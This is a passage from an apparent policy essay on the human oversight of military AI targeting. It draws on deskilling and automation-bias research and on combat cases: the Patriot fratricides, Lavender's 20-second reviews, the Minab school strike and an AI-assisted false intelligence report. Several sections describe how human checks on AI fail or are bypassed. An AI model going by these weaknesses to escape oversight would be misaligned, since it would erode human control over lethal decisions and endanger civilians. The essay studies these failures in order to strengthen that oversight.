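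A small corps also could not do the daily reviewing. Its 73 experts could test software, teach reviewers and investigate mistakes, but spending half an hour on each item would still require hundreds of other reviewers. Those reviewers would have much less training than a reactor operator, and they would be the first to encounter most of a system's errors.

The corps could, however, decide which units were fit to use a system at all. Paul Scharre has suggested that only a "high-reliability organisation", one that does dangerous work with very few accidents, can use autonomous weapons safely. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) applies the idea more widely and argues against deploying AI where the people around it cannot meet that standard. The Navy does something similar with a new ship. A team from headquarters examines the crew, and the reactor does not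 start until the director personally gives permission. A targeting cell that failed such an examination would have to work without the software until it passed, a limit few commanders have yet had to accept.

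## Whether overseers keep the skill to overrule a machine

A targeting cell that passes an examination this year could fail the same one in three years, even if nobody leaves. Bainbridge (1983) explained how in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work needs more skill than usual. But the machine has been doing the routine work that kept them in practice, so a formerly experienced operator may now run the plant like a beginner.

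The paper also gives reasons to doubt that classroom teaching can replace practice. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing whether they work, and they remember best what they use often. They also need time to build a picture of what is happening. People who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while someone who has to step in suddenly at an automated plant must act on very little information. Watching the machine doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

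Early experience with automation can also be misleading, because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned the job by running it manually. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. Many of the analysts who now check Maven's output presumably learned to read drone footage before software labelled it for them, so their performance today may be a poor guide to that of analysts who enlist in 2030.

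In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied this line of research to air defence. They wrote that supervising an automated system tends to erode people's skills and their situational awareness (their current grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). They also admitted that nobody understood well what the supervisor's job in air defence involved or how to train people for it.

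An overseer may fail to overrule a bad output because they have lost the skill, because they never acquired it while the machine did the work, or because they have it but defer to the machine anyway. Practice should help people who have lost the skill, and people who never had it need to learn it first. Neither does much for an analyst who can see that the machine has mistaken drainage pipes for a target but still approves the strike.

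### Pilots without their automation

The best-known test of lost skill comes from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of their automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Most could still fly by hand reasonably well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer.

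The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. All 16 had once learned to navigate without a flight computer, but none still practised it. Only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where they had to abandon the landing and climb away, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then gave the pilots false readings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. The researchers saw only 11 check it against the cockpit's other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty instrument until they had strayed from their assigned altitude. An overseer of AI has a similar task, and the results suggest that noticing a problem is easier than dealing with it. Pilots who said they practised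 such problems in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

The study tested each pilot once, so it cannot prove that automation caused the errors. But the pilots had neglected both their hand-eye and mental skills, and only the mental skills had seriously faded. This fits a 1971 experiment in which people trained to fly on instruments kept their hand-eye skills after four months without flying but lost much of their command of procedures. Reviewing a target nomination depends mostly on mental skills. An analyst has to remember to check the date of an intercept and to consider what else a truck nominated as a target could be.

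Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in their performance. This may be because following along while the machine works helps pilots keep their skills. It may also be that some pilots are more easily distracted, which would make them worse at both following the automation and navigating.

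### Doctors with the AI switched off

Telling pipes from launch tubes on film is a visual skill, which the flying tests hardly measured. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In these unaided colonoscopies, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent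 of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large drop for such experienced doctors, and critics doubted that AI alone had caused it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with that much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged many of the study's weaknesses. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which brought in more patients from the waiting list, and detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which might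 have happened by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed.

In a later trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such drop (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

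| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but their later unaided score was no better than their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. They had gained many months of experience by then, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

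The two studies' results are closer than they appear in headlines, because the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with a fall of up to about five points, which is close to the Polish estimate. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one centre and found no decline in unaided work. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the third study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. It also notes that some of the study's researchers had helped to develop the AI.

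Experienced people may therefore lose a visual skill quickly, but this is unproven. If the Polish decline was real, it happened even though the doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. Armed forces then could not assume that frequent unaided practice would preserve their overseers' skills.

### People who learn with the machine

The evidence on newcomers is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

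The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper reports 17 percent. They were not significantly faster on average. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is finding out what is wrong with code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. An overseer's job is closer to debugging than to writing code, so a trainee who learns with software that runs smoothly may miss the experience the job depends on.

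Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how developers used the assistant. Four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and sorted out their own errors averaged 65 percent, and they were nearly as quick as those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway.

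Larger studies suggest something similar. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the field, describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The decline was mainly among people who asked for solutions and was much smaller among those who asked for hints. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI. Those with AI got better marks, but 41 percent could not later recall a single line they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others.

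AI can also help people learn. The same overview describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain went mainly to people who had the assistant explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access.

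A targeting system could in principle do the same for analysts if it showed them why it labeled the truck a launcher and let them question that label. But software that presents a label, a confidence score and a button to approve is much closer to a finished solution than to a hint. All of these experiments were short, and an analyst who spends a year with a system might learn in ways that don't show up in an hour or a week.

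### Deferring to the machine

The largest relevant experiment on deference is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly or wholly obscured planes belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

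People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people with no background distrust AI, people with a little background trust it too much, and people with more learn when to question it.

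If that is right, a short general course on AI could make some overseers more likely to accept bad advice. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it measured people's existing knowledge and did not train anyone. Very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The study also counted how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong, so some people who held firm were rejecting good advice. People who had done well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often, and everyone changed them more when the task was harder. Skill at the military task may therefore protect against deference as much as knowledge of AI does.

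In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely to rely too much on the AI and less likely to distrust it without good reason. That is encouraging, but the cadets volunteered, and they took the test in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, when most people had more experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training made the difference. A second-year cadet with ten seconds and nothing at stake is also in a very different position from a captain on a night shift whose commander is waiting for targets.

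Experiments with working analysts are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on intelligence from public sources, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. In the only directly relevant test it found, ten expert reviewers accepted fake reports about cyber threats as genuine as often as they accepted real ones. No published experiment seems to have tested whether serving targeting analysts catch a system's errors.

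Deferring to software is often sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with help from two AI systems, and only 7.7 percent of their final answers differed from what both systems had suggested. With this help, they got 81.7 percent right, compared with just over a third when they worked alone. An analyst who approves nearly everything may therefore be working with good software, and a military can only tell by checking what the analyst does when the software is wrong.

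More accurate software makes the problem harder to see and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on each nomination and handles 12 a day. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the reviewer meets about 26 errors in a working year of 219 days. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, the reviewer meets fewer than three. Most people would check less carefully after months without a mistake.

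Overseers sometimes defer to a machine for reasons unrelated to skill. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, imagined an expert who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the machine may feel safer. More practice won't change that, but a commander can change it by treating a reasonable but mistaken rejection no more harshly than a mistaken approval.

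### What practice would cost

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a system generally behaves, but training someone to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic one. Target analysts can get realistic practice on an ordinary workstation, using old footage with the software's labels removed, but the crew of a ship's defensive gun needs a much more expensive simulator.

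Nobody seems to have worked out how much unaided practice a reviewer needs. American flying rules are a loose comparison: pilots lose the right to fly on instruments after six months without practice. The table shows how much reviewing time several illustrative practice schedules would take up for the 694 proficient reviewers in the earlier estimate, who each review for six hours a day, 219 days a year.

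| Unaided practice for each reviewer | Share of reviewing time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 694 |
| Three days every six months | 2.7% | 714 |
| One day a month | 5.5% | 735 |
| Half an hour every shift | 8.3% | 758 |
| One hour every shift | 16.7% | 833 |

Even the most demanding practice schedule adds only a fifth to the staff. With six-year tours, that would mean training about 167 new reviewers a year instead of 139. The greater risk is that units will skip the practice when they get busy, as short-staffed drone squadrons did with their training.

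Analysts could practice during real work, which could take less time than separate training. An analyst could study the film and record a judgment before seeing the software's label. This takes extra time but still produces a review, and it should help to maintain the skill. It may do less to keep the analyst's judgment independent, because participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft identification study also gave their own answers first, and many then switched.

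New analysts could learn to review without the software before they get access to it. If this added three months to the year they need to become proficient, a force on six-year tours would have to train about 146 people a year instead of 139, and a force on three-year tours about 397 instead of 347. The extra training seems worthwhile given the evidence on newcomers. The smaller increase on six-year tours also seems to be another reason to prefer longer tours.

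A test without AI at the end of that training would also help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for people who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. The study can't show that the contests made them learn better, and the paper's favored explanation is that the contests mostly filtered out people who had let AI do their practice for them. Such a filter would also benefit a military service that wants competent reviewers.

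Planted errors are the obvious way to keep reviewers alert. Adding one false nomination to each reviewer's queue every day would give them 219 errors a year to find, even if the software made only three. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, making the machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A force could reduce that risk by telling reviewers immediately afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't blame the software. It would also need a reliable way to remove planted targets before anyone attacks them, so it would be safer to keep the tests out of the live queue unless the force is sure of its safeguards. There seems to be no study of whether planted errors preserve skill over time.

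### When nobody learns who was right

Pilots and doctors can learn from their mistakes more easily than members of a targeting cell can, because they get better feedback. A pilot who drifts off altitude hears an alarm within moments. A laboratory can tell a doctor whether a growth was an adenoma, although a missed one may not come to light for years, if ever. After a strike on a truck, the cell usually finds out whether the weapon hit, but it is much harder to establish whether the truck was carrying launch tubes, especially from the air.

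The feedback reviewers do get may also gradually make them more willing to approve strikes. If an analyst rejects a real launcher and it fires the next day, the mistake will be widely known. If the analyst approves a strike on a builder's truck, the records may list it as a launcher destroyed. Reviewers who learn from such feedback would feel more expert as their judgment got worse. Long experience in the job might then be worth less than the earlier staffing estimates assume.

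A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can fly the plane, but twenty analysts who distrust their targeting software can't do all its work by hand, however skilled they are. Their cell has to attack fewer targets or wait. An analyst who knows this has one more reason to accept a doubtful nomination.

Reviewers could get accurate feedback on their decisions from files that investigators have checked on the ground, but there will be few of these during a war and they may take months to arrive. Exercises provide feedback sooner. The organisers know which trucks carry launchers because they put them there, so they can tell a reviewer the same afternoon which nominations were false. They can also introduce new decoys as the enemy does, so that reviewers learn to spot these as well as older ones.

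## How human review worked in combat

Combat decisions can't be checked against a set of known correct answers, so the public record of human review in war comes mostly from investigations of disasters. The best documented case involves the Patriot air defence system, which is far simpler than Maven. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing all three people aboard.

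### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it tracks and identifies objects, but an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with these systems for more than 35 years, thought the mode suited Safeguard much better than Patriot. Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where software can more easily misidentify objects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

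That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for anyone to approve each shot. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents, and the Army came home very confident in the automatic mode. It then cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more cautious.

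On 23 March 2003, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado, returning from a mission, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules let crews fire at such missiles in self-defence, and one crew fired at the Tornado. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

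On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, turned on its seeker and detected a US Navy F-18.

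An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Commanders had introduced the standby rule as an extra human check, but it contributed to the second accident. Under the new rule, readying a launcher amounted to a decision to fire, and the tactical director either did not know that or forgot it under pressure. Adding a fourth soldier to the control van would probably not have helped, because all four would have seen the same false track. More time would have helped only if the crew could have checked another source, such as a radar unaffected by the interference. Training looks more promising, because a director who had practised with launchers on standby should have known what an order to ready them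 would do. Designing the system to require a separate command to fire would have been even more reliable.

Hawley mainly blamed the Army's crew training, which concentrated on getting soldiers certified to join a shift. The Army's own board criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Psychologists distinguish routine expertise, or skill at a familiar task, from adaptive expertise, or the ability to handle unrehearsed situations. The drills built routine expertise, but crews needed adaptive expertise to deal with a false track during a real war, under a rule a few days old.

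After the accidents, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. It added oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training and taught crews to query the system about how it had classified a track. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that soldiers still left these jobs before they became truly proficient. When the Army tested upgraded software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley gave no figures, so it is hard to tell whether they had become rarer.

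This history gives reason to doubt that a specialist corps would be enough. Hawley and two colleagues admitted that nobody understood well how to train such supervisors, and twelve years later Hawley was still unsure what adequate training would look like.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, reacted more drastically. It barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so this in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The same precaution would have been too dangerous for a country under daily missile attack.

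### Twenty seconds a name

Patriot crews had very little time because they thought a missile was coming. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each name from a system called Lavender, although a suspect at home usually doesn't require such a quick decision.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. One officer said reviewers mainly had to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Reviewers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

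Keating cites the magazine's finding that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. That figure reportedly came from a manual check of a few hundred names. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. Checking whether a suspect was a man would have removed only the women among them. It would have missed other errors the officers described, such as a man who shared a fighter's name or had acquired a fighter's old phone.

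The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that being listed in it did not make someone an approved target. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers can spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require. Records of how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected would settle much of the dispute, but none seem to be public.

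If the officers' account is right, a shortage of people is a poor explanation. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which 100 reviewers working six productive hours a day could finish in 31 days. Israel called up roughly 300,000 reservists at the start of the war. Some reviewers would have needed Arabic and intelligence experience, but an army that size could presumably have found 100 suitable people. The officers also described pressure from above to produce more targets, which more reviewers alone would not have relieved.

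Extra time would have helped little unless reviewers also had to look at the underlying intelligence, such as who had used the phone and when. A reviewer with half an hour and only the software's rating to consult would not do much better than one with 20 seconds.

Many of the civilian deaths that the officers described would have occurred even if reviewers had carefully checked each target's identity. The officers said the army permitted a strike on a junior fighter even if it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The military replied that it weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If the officers were right, those deaths resulted from a commander's rule.

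### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) showed three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the site to Central Command, which was running the war. Newser, relaying the Washington Post, reported that the building's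 entry described it as a factory.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Outdated target data was a problem before AI targeting, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some of the American data was 10 or 20 years old.

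Senior commanders approved strikes in Iran despite database warnings that the intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

More skilled analysts might therefore not have saved the school, since one had already seen what mattered. Connecting the two databases might have saved it, as might a rule against striking any target with an expired entry until a named person had checked it again. American doctrine includes an optional step for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but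 it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

Such a check need not take long. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. At two minutes each, looking up the first day's 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, which four people could do in a day. The United States chose when to start the war, so it probably had time to do this first.

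The usual reviewers would have had trouble catching the error without such a search. Albergotti's sources said that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list and that human reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. But a reviewer who saw only current images and an entry that called the site military had little reason to request a comparison. The problem was the same as with the truck and the drainage pipes, though here the false label probably came from an old record.

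### What Maven had to do with it

How much AI contributed is still in dispute. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the mistake was human. The base was the kind of fixed target that the military selects well in advance, and Albergotti wrote that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

Later reports described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. The newsletter's headline overstates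 their account by mentioning only AI.

These accounts can be reconciled. If Maven drew on the official database, it could have recommended the school because a person had failed to update an entry years before. The error would then have come from the database, but a new recommendation may have made the old entry look more reliable than it was. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that is little evidence of how much the person knew.

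The inquiry could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has withheld its findings. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the findings would stay private until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. They seem to have still been unpublished in early December.

Former officials told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the AI had largely done what its makers programmed it to do and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. That explanation fits Lavender better than Minab, where commanders reportedly received a warning and chose to go ahead. They could have made the same choice with a much larger staff, although more staff might have made it quicker to heed the warning.

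Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reported that Palantir also changed Maven so that it would re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This seems a good use of software, because comparing thousands of entries with recent images and public maps is tedious for people and fairly easy for a machine. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for this kind of automatic check. But commanders already had automatic warnings in February, and a better warning would help only if someone had to resolve it before the strike.

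The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Analysts normally assess a strike in three stages, ending with a full review of satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that review for Minab by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage. Either way, officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use most of the findings for months.

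A year earlier, the same kind of review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, contradicted President Trump's claim that the sites had been "obliterated". The agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who remember that have a reason to keep doubts about a strike to themselves, and training will not change that.

### The people who looked for civilians

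The number of people who reviewed the first day's targets does not seem to be public. Albergotti mentions thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists in general, but most of them would not have looked at Minab shortly before the strike.

Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025. The programme called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks to them in depth before an attack. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

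Civilian-harm specialists look for what is missing from a target's file, such as the unmarked clinic behind the houses in the earlier example, whereas analysts mostly check whether the target matches its description in the file. In Minab, the specialists' job would have been to ask who used the buildings on and around the base.

Raw Story's *Hegseth 'set the stage' for killing 123 kids* (2026) reports that officials involved in the inquiry said the cuts helped "set the stage" for the strike. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Some of these officials may have been defending their own work, and nobody has shown publicly that the old team would have examined this building. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which is five days for ten people working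 ten hours a day, or 50 days for one person.

Restoring nine posts is probably the cheapest staffing change that could have affected Minab. The team would also have needed access to the target list before the war and a commander who would wait for its answer. Ten people could not have reviewed every target in the campaign. At half an hour each, 13,000 targets would have taken them 65 days, and the United States struck that many in 38. They would have had to concentrate on sites that were in towns or had old entries.

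Targeting was short of staff before any of these cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both remarks seem fair. Years of neglect help explain why nobody corrected the database, but commanders knew their data was old and could have struck fewer targets on the first day.

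### The ship that nobody boarded

Someone caught the error in the AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo after the report had circulated across the US military in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) based their CNN account, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, on four anonymous sources. According to Keating, one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

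Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). Nobody has explained publicly who found it or how. The discovery would count in favour of human review if a second analyst opened the original shipping records or an officer thought the story sounded wrong, but not if new intelligence happened to arrive in time.

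Having time probably helped, because a boarding takes hours to organise and a ship does not move far in that time. If the same analyst had misidentified a mobile launcher, commanders might have attacked it within minutes.

Having more people read the report would not have made much difference, because it seems to have alarmed people in many places before anyone doubted it. Requiring every important claim to link to its original source would have been more useful, since any of those readers could then have checked it. Training might also have helped the analyst, but CNN's sources did not say whether the analyst passed on a cargo claim that the AI had invented or misread an accurate summary. The first error would call for training in checking the AI's sources, and the second for more knowledge of nuclear components.

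### Errors that people caught

The public would probably never have heard of the mistake about the ship if officials had found it a day earlier. Failures of review become known through wreckage and official inquiries, but any record of a rejected target nomination stays in a classified log. The public record therefore makes human review look worse than it is, though nobody can say by how much.

Review appears to remove some proposed targets. About 5,300 of the aim points nominated in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17 percent, never reached the joint target list. Many were presumably duplicates or low priorities, and the Air Force's summary does not give the number that were mistakes.

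Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Analysts could have corrected many of the software's labels if they had had time to check the images. The software has changed a lot since then, so the gap may have closed.

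There is less evidence that people and software together harm fewer civilians than people did alone. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, which had increased. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the software did not necessarily cause the increase.

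The clearest successes are much older and involve warnings of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training scenario on the live system. Officers contacted the sites that operated the warning satellites and radars and learned within minutes that none had detected any missiles.

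In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new and not yet trustworthy, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He knew the system unusually well because he had helped write its operating instructions. Even so, he was partly guessing, and later put his confidence at about 50%.

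In both cases, the overseers could check the warning against independent radars. Petrov also knew enough about nuclear strategy to find the warning implausible, and enough about the satellites to doubt them. The reviewers of the Minab target had satellite images too, but the entry they were checking already labeled the building. If they had started with a recent, unlabeled image, someone might have questioned why a naval base had a sports field and pink walls.

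## Needing fewer overseers through earlier control and limits on use

If reviewers often lack the facts they need just before a strike, people might control AI better by making more decisions earlier. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, calls last-moment human overrides the "least trustworthy" way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat.

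In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have to judge each white van they see by its movements, its timing and how it differs from local traffic. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can in principle put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Any rule also has to balance missed threats against attacks on harmless vans, and Santoro wants doctrine, law and accountable leaders to set that balance beforehand.

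Suppose 1,000 white vans pass through a district and ten carry explosives. A loose setting might flag nine of the ten and 5 percent of the harmless vans, or about 50. A strict setting might flag six of the ten and 0.5 percent of the harmless vans, or about five. A few people can choose a setting once for every van, but someone has to choose again when conditions change. In a district where only one van in 1,000 carries explosives, nearly nine in ten of the vans that the strict setting flags would be harmless.

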